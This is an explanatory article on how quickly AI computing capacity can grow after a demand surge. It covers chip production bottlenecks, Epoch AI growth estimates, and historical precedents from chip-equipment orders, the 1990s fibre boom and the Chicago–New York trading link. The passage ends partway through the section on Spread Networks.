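# How Quickly Computing Capacity Can Be Expanded When Demand Jumps

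## What it takes to add computing capacity

Computing capacity is the amount of computing work the world's machines can do in a given time. It grows when companies make chips, build them into servers and connect the servers to power, and it has grown for decades. Suppose demand jumped from one month to the next, so that buyers would pay several times the old price for computing, perhaps because somebody found a program that earned a large sum for every hour it ran. How much more capacity would exist after a week, a year and five years?

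Engineers use "compute" to mean both computing work and the hardware that can do it. Installed capacity is all the hardware in working order at a given moment, as opposed to what factories produce in a year. Even a buyer with unlimited money can't get more than the installed capacity until factories make more hardware.

### From a design to a running machine

The most important hardware for AI is the AI accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs or Google's TPUs. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, production takes several interdependent steps and grows only as fast as the slowest of them.

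Engineers at Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD first decide which circuits the chip will have and how to arrange them on the silicon. At tape-out, they send the finished design to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon discs called wafers. Most of these companies own no fab, and nearly all of them use the same manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. During wafer processing, the fab builds the circuits layer by layer on a wafer, which workers then cut into separate chips, or dies. The finest layers require an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes.

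A bare processor die is of little use to an AI model because it cannot access data fast enough. TSMC therefore uses CoWoS, its advanced packaging process for AI chips, to connect the dies closely to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro then put the packaged chips into racks. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes the racks as also containing thousands of less costly parts for networking, power and cooling. Finally, technicians install the racks in a data centre. A single accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and the whole site draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, so a million accelerators need about two gigawatts.

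Making and installing chips takes months even when every production line has spare capacity. In its estimates of where the 2025 chip supply went, Epoch AI assumes that fabs make the processor dies roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens roughly eight weeks before. Installation adds more time. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that about three months passed between delivery and first revenue, and it had cut that to weeks by the end of the year. A die made today therefore starts work in about four to seven months. Designing a new advanced accelerator normally takes longer than that, so in the first year after a jump in demand, factories are mostly limited to making chips that have already been designed.

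### Four ways to respond

The quickest response is to put existing machines to a new use, which takes a contract and new software but no manufacturing. By May 2026 Anthropic, developer of the Claude models, had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by its competitor xAI, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has a capacity of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, meaning that its chips together are as fast as about 300,000 Nvidia H100s.

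Much more of the existing compute could be reassigned. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20 per cent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Giving them all the rest would have multiplied their compute five to seven times without adding to the world total. Most of those machines were presumably busy ranking posts and advertisements, serving cloud customers and running other companies' models, and their owners would want to be paid. The world's office servers would add little, because AI chips are better than ordinary processors at the arithmetic AI needs by several orders of magnitude, according to Carpinelli and her co-authors, economists at the Bank of Italy. Reuse is the only response that can matter within a week. It is also why the installed stock is relevant to the idea of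 a hardware overhang, a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software does.

Switching existing production lines to a different chip is slower, but still possible within a year. A line that makes phone processors on a given process node (a generation of chip manufacturing) can make accelerator dies on the same node if a suitable design has already reached tape-out. The switch leaves other customers without those phone processors, and contracts may prevent it. The accelerators are ready after the months of processing and packaging described above.

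Manufacturers can also get more output from existing lines by shortening maintenance stops, cutting the waiting time between steps, and raising the yield, which is the share of dies on a wafer that work. Engineers can start on this immediately, but the gains are gradual and usually modest, because plants that cost tens of billions of dollars already run day and night in normal times. The gains can be much larger after a slump, when lines are half empty.

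Building new lines is the slowest way to add capacity, because a new fab takes years to build, but the amount it can add has no fixed limit. A company needs new clean rooms, tools from a handful of suppliers, and people who can tune the process until enough dies work for the line to be profitable. Carpinelli and colleagues list that know-how and the cost among the barriers that keep the number of chipmakers small.

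A buyer in a hurry would pay for all four responses at once, so they overlap. A large part of the practical question is how much capacity the faster ones can add before the slower ones take effect.

### Elasticity and the scarcest input

Economists measure such a response by supply elasticity, the percentage by which output rises within a stated time when price rises by one per cent. The elasticity depends on the period chosen. Epoch AI reports that the hourly rental price of AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. If that rise led to no new hardware within a week, the elasticity over a week was zero. Suppose (the figures are invented) that it made output 3 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been after one year, and 60 per cent higher after five. The elasticity would then be 0.1 over one year and 2 over five. It would be higher over the longer period only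 because more of the four responses would have had time to work.

Only growth beyond the existing trend counts as a response to a price rise. AI compute is already growing severalfold a year because of orders that buyers placed long ago, so rapid growth after a price rise does not by itself prove that supply is elastic.

While supply is fixed, price determines who gets the existing machines. Epoch AI expected in May 2026 that a compute crunch would make the most capable models more expensive for those willing to pay, while everyday users shifted to smaller, cheaper ones. For the longer term, Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, expects demand rather than supply to limit how many AI systems of a certain kind run by 2050, citing the industry's ability to meet demand for processors over the past half-century. That inference seems fair over decades, but it is of little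 use for predicting a single year, because a fifty-year average hides the years in which buyers had to wait.

How much a price rise can expand capacity also depends on which input is short. Processor dies, memory, packaging and electricity are complementary inputs, so an accelerator needs all of them, and more of one does not make up for less of another. In the short run, computing capacity is therefore only as elastic as the supply of the scarcest input. If the industry has processor dies for 1,000 accelerators in a given month, memory for 600, packaging for 500 and power for 800, it can put 500 accelerators to work. Doubling the supply of dies would not raise that number. Expanding packaging capacity by a fifth would raise it to 600, at which point memory would become the limit and more packaging would not help.

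Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, but only about 12 per cent of the output of advanced processor dies. They could have had about eight times as many dies if they had obtained every advanced wafer, but all the remaining packaging and HBM would have let them finish only about a tenth more chips. Switching wafer lines to AI chips would therefore have added very little that year without new packaging and HBM capacity. The estimate may somewhat understate how much HBM output could grow, because the companies that make it also make memory for phones, cars and games consoles, and can shift some production to HBM. Prices of memory for those products did rise in 2025 as AI demand grew.

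A calculator on a Stanford course page applies the same principle to growth rates. It limits the growth of effective supply to the lowest of the rates for chips, memory, energy and network, with the caveat that these factors are not fully independent. The principle is more reliable for quantities than for growth rates. On the figures above, even if the output of advanced wafers had stopped growing in 2025, AI chip output would still have had room to multiply, because AI used such a small share of those wafers.

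Electricity also has to be available where the data centres are. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that a country can have enough power overall while the region with the data centres lacks the lines to deliver it, and that companies can sometimes plan or contract for a large power station faster than anyone can build the high-voltage line. Finished accelerators then sit in a warehouse and do no computing, even though they count as production.

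### Stock and flow

Even a very large increase in chip production changes installed capacity only gradually, because new chips add to an existing stock. The pace depends on how fast that stock was growing beforehand.

If the stock of computing hardware grows by a factor of g each year and no machines wear out, a stock of S today was S/g a year ago. The past year's additions are therefore S − S/g, which is a share 1 − 1/g of today's stock. This means two-thirds of all hardware is less than a year old when g = 3, compared with one-eleventh when g = 1.1.

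Now take g = 3 and a stock of 100. In a normal year production adds 200 and the stock reaches 300. If production doubles at once, it adds 400 and the stock reaches 500. In general the stock after a year of doubled production is 2g − 1 times what it was at the start:

| Yearly growth factor g | Share of stock added in the past year | Stock after a normal year (start = 100) | Stock after a year of doubled production |
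|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 110 | 120 |
| 2 | 50% | 200 | 300 |
| 2.5 | 60% | 250 | 400 |
| 3 | 67% | 300 | 500 |

In a slow-growing industry, even doubling output adds little to the stock of hardware after a year (120 instead of 110). In a fast-growing industry, doubling output leaves the world with two-thirds more hardware than it would have had.

Doubling production adds little capacity within a week. A stock that triples in a year grows by about 2 per cent a week, so doubled production would bring about 4 per cent. Assuming that production doubles at once is also optimistic, because months pass between wafer and data centre. If production follows its normal path for half a year and runs at twice that path afterwards, a stock of 100 reaches about 427 after a year, compared with 500 if production doubles immediately.

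The formula is a poor guide to growth over five years. A stock that tripled every year would be 243 times as large after five years, and that growth would have to be funded. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of gross world product, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep growing quickly after that year.

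### The growth rate of installed AI compute

The main source for AI's current g is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that infers chip numbers from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It covers the five largest designers, counts their chips in H100-equivalents, and does not subtract retired chips. Leaving out retirements matters little when growth is this fast. If the stock triples every year, chips more than two years old make up only a ninth of it. A more serious problem is that the database counts delivered chips whether or not they are running. Sales up to the end of 2025 came to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of those were in operation by then if chips take three months to go into use after sale, or about 12 million if they take six.

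Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity tripled during 2025, and that 2.7 times as much capacity was added that year as in 2024. In January 2026, it estimated that total capacity had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, a period that includes the rush after the release of ChatGPT. Its most recent measurement of the trend, from 29 October 2026, found that quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold growth in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, appear in the company's accounts.

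The growth rates of additions and of the total stock are consistent. If additions grow by a steady factor each year, the stock's growth factor approaches the same value. The stock tripled during 2025, from 1 unit to 3, so that year added 2 units. If 2026 adds 2.5 times as much, or 5 units, the stock will reach 8 units, about 2.7 times its size a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a similar figure, dated 18 November 2026, of 2.6-fold growth in compute capacity over a year.

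Part of the growth comes from better chips and part from more of them. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of Google TPUs shipped through Broadcom, Google's design partner, rose by about 65 per cent, while their total computing power doubled. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, made in 2025, projected that the world's stock of computing power would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, combining a factor of 1.35 from more efficient chips with 1.65 from greater production. Growth has been faster than that so far, but the division is useful because a sudden rise in price affects the two parts differently. Within a year it can bring more chips, but hardly any better ones beyond those already in development.

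The world's stock of AI compute grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so about 63 per cent of it is less than a year old. A stock of 100 would normally reach 270 in a year, or 440 if production doubled immediately.

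## Chip orders and the book-to-bill ratio, from the 1990s to today

Chipmakers whose lines are full must buy more machines for printing, etching and polishing wafers before they can make more chips. Specialised toolmakers build those machines, so their orders jump when demand for chips does. SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's trade association, collected the toolmakers' order figures from 1991 to 2016. The figures cover several booms and slumps, and can be used to work out how long the toolmakers took to respond.

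### How SEMI compiled the ratio

Bookings are the new orders received in a period, and billings are the goods shipped and invoiced in it. The book-to-bill ratio is bookings divided by billings, so a ratio of 1.20 means that $120 of orders came in for every $100 of equipment shipped. The figures in SEMI's monthly releases counted chipmaking equipment, not chips, and covered the worldwide business of toolmakers headquartered in North America (SEMI, 2016). The companies sent their numbers to an outside financial firm, David Powell, Inc., which compiled them without an audit.

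SEMI averaged bookings and billings over three months because a few expensive machines can distort a single month. Averaging also delays the signal. If orders jump from 100 to 150 a month and stay there, the published figure is 117 in the first month, 133 in the second and 150 in the third. The series also leaves out ASML, which is Dutch, and the Japanese toolmakers, for whom the Semiconductor Equipment Association of Japan (SEAJ) published its own ratio. The Semiconductor Industry Association had earlier published a ratio for chips.

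SEMI published its last book-to-bill ratio, for December 2016, in January 2017. SEMI (2017) said it stopped because some participants no longer considered order data necessary for their industry analysis.

### From orders to waiting times

The ratio matters because of its effect on the backlog, the orders that a company has accepted but not yet shipped:

new backlog = old backlog + bookings − billings

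Bookings here are net of cancellations. If the company serves customers in order and maintains its current pace, a new customer's wait in months is roughly the backlog divided by monthly billings.

Suppose a toolmaker has a backlog of 400 tools and ships 100 a month, so customers wait four months. Orders then jump to 150 a month. The book-to-bill ratio rises to 1.5, and the backlog starts growing by 50 a month. If the toolmaker can't raise its output, the backlog reaches 900 after ten months and a new customer waits nine months. If it instead ships 5 more each month than the month before, shipments reach 150 in the eleventh month, when the backlog is only 675 and the wait is four and a half months.

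In both cases the ratio was 1.5 at the start, so it did not show how fast supply would respond. A falling ratio is just as ambiguous. If orders rise to 150 for one month and then drop back to 100, the toolmaker has a backlog of 450, a ratio of 1 and a wait of four and a half months. The company that raised its output by half has the same ratio and wait, and only its billings are different. The speed of a response therefore has to be judged by how soon billings catch up with bookings.

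SEMI's figures include two months with nearly the same ratio but very different orders. In June 2000, at the height of a boom, toolmakers booked $2.86 billion and shipped $2.26 billion, a ratio of about 1.27, according to Vision Systems Design's *SEMI book-to-bill ratio increases to 0.54*. In June 2002 the ratio was 1.28, but Vision Systems Design's *June book-to-bill ratio shows seven months of bookings growth* (2002) put orders at only $1.16 billion. The industry was then recovering from a slump, and by September 2002 the ratio was below 1 again.

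### The boom and bust of 1999 to 2001

The boom started from a low point. Monthly orders had peaked at $1.63 billion in November 1997. By September 1998 they had fallen to $481 million, the lowest SEMI had recorded until then, according to Vision Systems Design's *Market vision*. Theodore O'Neill, an analyst quoted in Tech Monitor (1998), calculated that orders would need four consecutive quarters of 33 per cent growth to regain their level of a year earlier. Orders grew by almost exactly that much, reaching $1.51 billion in September 1999.

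| Month | Bookings ($ billion) | Billings ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1998 | 0.48 | about 0.85 | 0.56 |
| January 1999 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| June 1999 | 1.45 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| September 1999 | 1.51 | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| November 1999 | 1.70 | 1.53 | 1.11 |
| January 2000 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.34 |
| June 2000 | 2.86 | 2.26 | 1.27 |
| October 2000 | 2.99 | 2.57 | 1.16 |
| April 2001 | 0.71 | 1.68 | 0.42 |
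| September 2001 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.64 |

From trough to peak, toolmakers' orders grew sixfold in 25 months and their shipments threefold. Shipments lagged orders by several months. Vision Systems Design (1999) reported orders of $1.45 billion for June 1999, and toolmakers were shipping at that rate by October, when billings were $1.48 billion according to Semiconductor Digest's *SEMI posts October book-to-bill ratio of 1.17* (2000). In *Semiconductor Equipment and Materials International Reports Record Orders*, Shepard (2000) reported orders of $2.2 billion for January 2000, which shipments took about five months to match.

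That delay is close to the time needed to build a machine. *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Cohen, Ho and colleagues, 2003) reports an average manufacturing time of 4.5 months at one of the largest toolmakers of the period. So for more than a year, toolmakers as a group kept up with a steep rise in orders, with a delay of one production cycle. They never matched the $2.72 billion in orders of April 2000. They may have reached the limit of their plants, or customers may have cancelled or postponed deliveries before the machines were finished.

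Much of the growth in shipments only put idle capacity back to work. A rough way to separate this from expansion is to count only growth above the previous record as expansion. The previous record for shipments is hard to establish, but it was probably not much above the record for orders, $1.63 billion. Shipments returned to about that level in January 2000, having nearly doubled in 16 months. They then rose by about another 60 per cent by October, which looks like real expansion.

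Growth of sixty per cent in nine months is fast for makers of such complicated machines, but it somewhat overstates how quickly they could expand. Orders had been recovering since late 1998, so companies had more than a year to hire people and find suppliers before the expansion appeared in the figures. Some plants may also have had spare capacity even in 1997. The figures are in dollars, so more expensive machines also count as growth.

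The upturn ended with hardly any warning. SEMI's research director, Elizabeth Schumann, attributed a dip in September 2000 orders to seasonal factors. She didn't expect the cycle to end, pointing to the equivalent of 50 large new fabs that the industry expected to open in 2001, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Semi Equipment Industry Posts $2.8B September Orders* (2000). Orders and shipments both peaked in October. The ratio then fell every month, to 0.99 in December, 0.80 in January and 0.59 in March. The April figure, 0.42, was the lowest in ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chip-Equipment Orders Drop 41% in April* (2001).

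By September 2001 orders were 79 per cent below their peak, based on the revised figures in Vision Systems Design's *North American semiconductor equipment book-to-bill ratio rose in October*. A toolmaker that had ordered a new factory in the autumn of 2000 would have opened it during this slump. North American toolmakers' monthly shipments did not return even to their March 2001 level until March 2017, according to I-Connect007's *N.A. Semiconductor Equipment Industry Posts March 2017 Billings* (2017).

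### The rebound of 2009 and 2010

The financial crisis caused a deeper fall. In February 2009 the ratio was 0.48, and CIOL (2009) quoted SEMI's Dan Tracy as saying that bookings were the lowest since the programme began in 1991. Bookings fell slightly further in March, to $246 million, less than a twelfth of the peak in 2000. Shipments reached their low in April.

| Month | Bookings ($ billion) | Billings ($ billion) | Ratio |
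|---|---|---|---|
| March 2009 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| April 2009 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| August 2009 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.06 |
| November 2009 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| February 2010 | 1.25 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| March 2010 | 1.33 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| April 2010 | 1.44 | 1.28 | 1.13 |
| May 2010 | 1.53 | 1.34 | 1.13 |
| June 2010 | 1.73 | 1.47 | 1.18 |
| July 2010 | 1.84 | 1.49 | 1.23 |
| August 2010 | 1.82 | 1.55 | 1.17 |
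| September 2010 | 1.62 | 1.57 | 1.03 |

Toolmakers' shipments quadrupled in the 16 months to August 2010, a faster rise than in the boom ten years earlier. Circuits Assembly's *Semi Fab Orders Still Peaking* (2010) noted that shipments were then at their highest since September 2007. Because toolmakers had shipped as much three years earlier, the same rough test as before suggests that practically all of this growth came from bringing back capacity they already had.

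Toolmakers also caught up with their orders faster. *Semi Gear Demand Spikes in July* (Circuits Assembly, 2010) gives monthly figures for the first half of the year. April shipments matched February orders, and June shipments matched April orders, a delay of about two months, compared with four or five in the earlier boom. Toolmakers may have had half-built machines left over from the slump, but monthly totals are too coarse to confirm this.

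The strain was mild, judging by the backlog formula. Bookings exceeded billings in every month from February to July 2010, by a total of about $1.4 billion. With the ratio between 1.13 and 1.23, those six months added about one month's work to the toolmakers' backlog. Orders peaked in July and fell by 11 per cent in September alone, according to *NA semiconductor equipment industry posts Sept. 2010 book-to-bill ratio of 1.03* (2010). By October 2011 the ratio had fallen to 0.74 (SEMI, 2011).

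For AI, the rebound of 2010 is a poor precedent if demand jumps while plants are busy. That was the situation in the spring of 2026, when ASML said that demand for chips exceeded supply, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. The expansion of 2000 is a closer precedent, but the 60 per cent growth that year was in shipments of machines. Chip output grows more slowly because new machines, like new chips, only add to an existing stock. The machines also need time to start producing. According to Cohen and his co-authors, the whole process, from the first forecast of an order to installation, takes about a year, and sometimes longer for lithography tools.

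### Inflated and cancelled orders

Orders for machines would swing widely even if every customer ordered exactly what it needed. A chipmaker with 100 machines might replace ten each year. If it wants 10 per cent more capacity, its orders double to 20 machines that year. If its sales then hold steady at the higher level, its orders fall by about half, to ten or eleven.

Fear of a shortage makes the swings larger. A customer who expects suppliers to ration their output has a reason to order more than it needs, or to place the same order with two suppliers, and then cancel the surplus. Researchers call these phantom orders. Cohen and his co-authors cite late 1994, when Motorola's customers ordered far too many mobile phones because they worried about a shortage.

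Duplicate orders are less of a problem with specialised chip tools, because chipmakers usually buy each type of machine from a single supplier, but they can inflate their forecasts instead. Large chipmakers tell suppliers which machines they intend to buy, sometimes two years or more ahead. These forecasts, or soft orders, aren't binding, and firm orders come only three to six months before delivery. Building a machine can take longer than that, so a supplier who wants to deliver on time must often start before the customer has committed to buying it.

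Cohen and colleagues studied how one toolmaker dealt with this, using 143 soft orders from a major chipmaker. The chipmaker cancelled 43 of them and changed the delivery date of 76 of the other 100. The researchers inferred how the toolmaker weighed its risks from the dates on which it started work, assuming it was minimising its costs. It appeared to give a finished machine sitting unsold for a month about three times as much weight as delivering a month late, and a cancellation about twice as much.

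Under those weights, finishing a machine a month early costs the toolmaker three units and finishing a month late costs one. Without cancellations, its total cost is lowest when the chance of finishing late is three times the chance of finishing early, so it would plan to deliver three machines out of four late. The risk of cancellation would make it start later still. The chipmaker has the opposite priorities, since a missing machine can leave an expensive fab idle.

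In ordinary times the resulting delay was small, averaging a little under 0.4 months. It was also hard to shorten by changing costs. In the researchers' simulation, doubling the supplier's cost of lateness cut the average delay by only 0.15 months, and halving both storage and cancellation costs had about the same effect.

The delays grew much longer when the industry was busy. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) followed 3,031 soft orders that one very large chipmaker placed with 78 suppliers between September 1999 and July 2001. Only 53.2 per cent became firm orders. The period includes the collapse of 2001, so many of the cancellations may have been due to falling demand rather than deliberately exaggerated orders.

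The researchers then compared each supplier's delivery times with the share of earlier orders that the chipmaker had cancelled there. They used SEMI's ratio to separate upturns from downturns. When the ratio was above 1, the estimated delay associated with cancellations rose from 19.5 days at a cancellation rate of zero to 91.2 days at 45 per cent. In a downturn it rose only from 7.6 to 14.1 days. Suppliers with full order books had other customers to serve, and seem to have given the unreliable forecasts the lowest priority.

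The chipmaker also distrusted its suppliers, and cancelled more orders at those that had delivered late. The paper reports that a week of lateness raised the likelihood of cancellation by 19 percentage points. That seems too high, because in the type of statistical model it uses, a coefficient of 0.19 changes a probability near one half by only about 5 points. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The study also covers only one, unusually powerful buyer, and smaller chipmakers may not have been able to cancel so freely.

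Suppose a supplier's forecast orders double from 100 to 200. If 70 per cent of forecasts normally turn into purchases but only 40 per cent do in a rush, real demand has risen only from 70 to 80, and a factory built for 200 would be mostly idle. Suppliers therefore doubt a surge until they see firm orders or money, which slows their response even when the surge is real.

Suppliers are sometimes right to doubt large orders. Boeing's suppliers doubted its optimistic forecast for 1997 and couldn't fill its large orders, but a year later, after the Asian financial crisis, their caution looked wise. The boom in orders for chipmaking tools also overstated demand. In 2001, SEMI's president said that cancellations of orders SEMI had already counted contributed significantly to the fall in bookings, according to Vision Systems Design's *Book-to-bill ratio drops steadily* (2001).

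Cohen and his co-authors suggest that buyers pay a fee when they cancel, or accept and pay for machines early. An AI company with enough cash could do both, and could also pay deposits. That would deal with the fear of cancellation, but a supplier would still have to believe that demand will outlast its current orders before it builds a new plant. Ren (2003), in *Sharing forecast information in a supply chain*, found that long relationships can lead buyers to forecast honestly, most easily when the industry is stable, so a sudden rush for chips is about the least favourable case.

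### What has replaced the ratio

SEMI kept reporting billings after 2016 but stopped issuing monthly press releases about them in February 2022, according to its *Billings Report*. SEMI and SEAJ also produce a worldwide report that divides billings into 24 types of equipment and seven regions. Since January 2017, that report has included bookings only for back-end equipment, which tests, assembles and packages finished chips. SEMI had therefore stopped counting orders for wafer-processing tools three years before the chip shortage that began in 2020.

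Billings are good evidence of how much toolmakers deliver, but they reflect a jump in orders only after the machines ship. For earlier signs, analysts turned to the bookings and backlogs that individual companies report, above all ASML's. In January 2025 ASML said it would also stop publishing its bookings, because they were too "lumpy" and made its share price jump. Reuters' *ASML to stop publishing most-closely watched metric* (2025), which reported the decision, adds that orders take about six to 18 months to fill, so a single quarter's figure is hard to interpret.

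ASML published quarterly bookings for the last time in January 2026. They came to €13.2 billion for the final quarter of 2025, more than twice the €6.32 billion analysts had expected, according to The Standard's *ASML posts record orders on AI chip demand hikes 2026 outlook*. Sales in that quarter were €9.7 billion, so the book-to-bill ratio was about 1.36. ASML (2026) reported a backlog of €38.8 billion, or about 14 months of sales at the 2025 rate. The wait for a new machine was probably longer, since ASML's sales also include servicing old ones.

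## Networks built for profit: the fibre boom of 1996 to 2001 and high-frequency trading after 2009

Makers of chip tools tend to doubt a sudden rush of orders, which slows their expansion. In the late 1990s, by contrast, telecommunications investors greatly overestimated how fast internet traffic was growing and paid for more cable than the internet could use. After 2009, trading firms paid for a much smaller project, a faster connection between Chicago and New York, and could have it within about a year once they chose the right technology.

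### Cables, lasers and spare fibre

An optical fibre is a thread of glass that carries data as pulses of laser light. To open a long-distance route, a carrier (a company that sells data transmission) must get permission to cross other people's land, then dig a trench for a cable with many fibres inside. Because the digging costs far more than the glass, carriers bury many more fibres than they need at first and leave the spare ones dark, without lasers or receivers at the ends.

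Between 1996 and 2001, carriers sold shares and bonds to pay for new long-distance cables, and several laid them along the same routes between large cities. Most of the new fibre was still unused when the money ran out, and some of the builders went bankrupt.

Carriers could also add capacity without digging new trenches, by using wavelength-division multiplexing. This technique sends laser light of several colours through the same fibre at once, with each colour carrying its own stream of data. A filter at the far end separates the colours. Going from one colour to 40 multiplies the fibre's capacity by 40, and technicians only have to change the equipment at the ends and at the amplifier stations along the way.

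The two kinds of growth multiply each other. If a carrier has ten times as many fibres on a route and each carries ten times as much data, the route can carry a hundred times as much. This helps explain why the boom produced too much capacity. Even a carrier that had correctly judged how much fibre it needed at the start could have had too much once better lasers let each fibre carry more.

### What investors believed about traffic

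The case for laying all this cable rested largely on the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. James Crowe, head of the carrier Level 3, used the claim in late 2000 to persuade financial analysts that American carriers would be short of fibre for years. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. Andrew Odlyzko notes in *Internet traffic growth* that Business Week was still printing the three-month figure in October 2000.

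Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Labs, had been estimating the real traffic with his colleague Kerry Coffman. He pointed out in *Internet growth* that traffic doubling every three months would grow 16-fold a year, or almost 17 million-fold in six years. The table compares that growth with estimates of the traffic on American internet backbones, the main long-distance links.

| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every three months since 1994 |
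|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 | 16 |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 4,200 |
| 1997 | 2,500 to 4,000 | 67,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1999 | 10,000 to 16,000 | 17 million |
| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 | 270 million |

The claim that internet traffic doubled every three months was close to true in 1995 and 1996, when traffic grew about a hundredfold. From 1997 traffic went back to roughly doubling each year, with annual growth of between 70 and 150 per cent. Extrapolating the three-month rate from 1994 would have overestimated traffic at the end of 2000 by a factor of around 10,000.

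Public information was enough to show that the claimed rate was implausible. Odlyzko calculated that, at that rate, half a billion internet users would each have accounted for about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most of them had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

His own estimates were less certain than this refutation, because most internet providers kept their traffic figures secret and he often had to rely on indirect evidence. CAIDA, an internet research group, blamed the same secrecy for the five years it took for true growth figures to emerge. The consulting firm RHK thought traffic was tripling every year. But people who had looked at data disagreed far less with each other than with the popular claim. Over a three-year building plan, traffic would grow to 8 times its starting level if it doubled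 each year, 27 times if it tripled, and 4,096 times if the popular claim were true.

One network, SWITCH, which connects Swiss universities, supplied figures for both the traffic and the capacity of the link it rented across the Atlantic. It raised the link's capacity from 8 to 24 megabits per second between November and December 1998, and from 64 to 310 megabits per second during the second half of 2000. Between May 1996 and February 2001, capacity grew by 165 per cent a year and traffic by 88 per cent, so over the whole period capacity multiplied by about 100 and traffic by about 20.

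SWITCH was a single small customer, so its upgrades show how quickly someone could rent more of the existing stock of cable, not how quickly that stock grew. They are better evidence about demand, since they show that more capacity didn't by itself bring more use. The link had been badly congested before SWITCH tripled its capacity, yet traffic grew only slightly faster for a short while and then returned to its usual growth rate.

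Odlyzko considered some of the unused capacity useful, because people want quick responses and a mostly empty link provides them. People bought fast computers for the same reason and left them idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Steady growth also limits how long an overbuilt network stays empty. If traffic doubles each year, a network with 16 times the capacity it needs fills in four years, provided nobody upgrades the lasers. A later paper by Odlyzko reports that traffic kept growing at close to that rate. Carriers that had borrowed to build often couldn't wait that long, but their cables stayed in the ground and were available to whoever bought them.

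The lasers did improve. Odlyzko had calculated that growth at the mythical rate would have required more than 600,000 coast-to-coast links of 2.5 gigabits per second, far more than all existing fibre could carry. By 2012, equipment for one cable between Chicago and New York could send 80 wavelengths of 100 gigabits per second each through a single pair of fibres, according to Converge Digest, and the operator could add it without interrupting service. At 8 terabits per second per pair, fewer than 200 pairs would match the capacity of the 600,000 links.

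### Why a millisecond was worth money

The owner of that cable, Spread Networks, had built it for high-frequency traders, who use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second. They want the route because of two products that track the same American share index, the S&P 500. One is the E-mini, a futures contract traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, and the other is SPY, a fund whose shares trade on exchanges with computers in New Jersey. When the value of the index changes, the E-mini's price in Chicago usually moves first.

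Suppose the futures price jumps in Chicago. For a few milliseconds, the offers to sell SPY shares in New Jersey remain at the old price. The first trader to react can buy those shares and sell futures at the higher price. The exchange processes orders one at a time, so a trader who arrives a microsecond later may get nothing. The firms that posted the offers also race to withdraw them, because they lose money if a trader buys first.

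Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found about a thousand such opportunities a day between the two products. They valued these at around $75 million a year, or roughly $300 each. Extrapolating to similar pairs of securities, they thought the total was in the billions but hesitated to give a precise figure.

In *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (2013), Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest estimated that traders earned about $500 million on SPY alone over the 28 months to August 2012, almost three times as much per year. They assumed that traders earned the full price change of 2.5 cents on each of the 20 billion extra shares traded in response to Chicago, which seems generous. On either estimate, a few successful traders could pay for a link costing several million dollars, but a link costing hundreds of millions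 needed many customers.

### Spread Networks and the microwave towers

In 2007 Dan Spivey devised a strategy for a New York hedge fund to exploit price differences between New York and Chicago, but he couldn't get access to the fastest line. He found an investor to help build a faster one, Jim Barksdale, the former head of Netscape. Construction was well under way by early 2009, and was kept secret so that competitors wouldn't copy the idea. Their company, Spread Networks, unveiled the cable in June 2010. Customers were using it by 16 August, with a guaranteed round trip of 13.33 milliseconds (Spread Networks, 2010). The project took about three years from idea to service, including about a year and a half of heavy construction.

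Older cables followed railway lines and went around mountains. Spread dug a new, nearly straight trench 827 miles long. The usual cost figure of $300 million is a press estimate and excludes the equipment customers needed to light their fibres.

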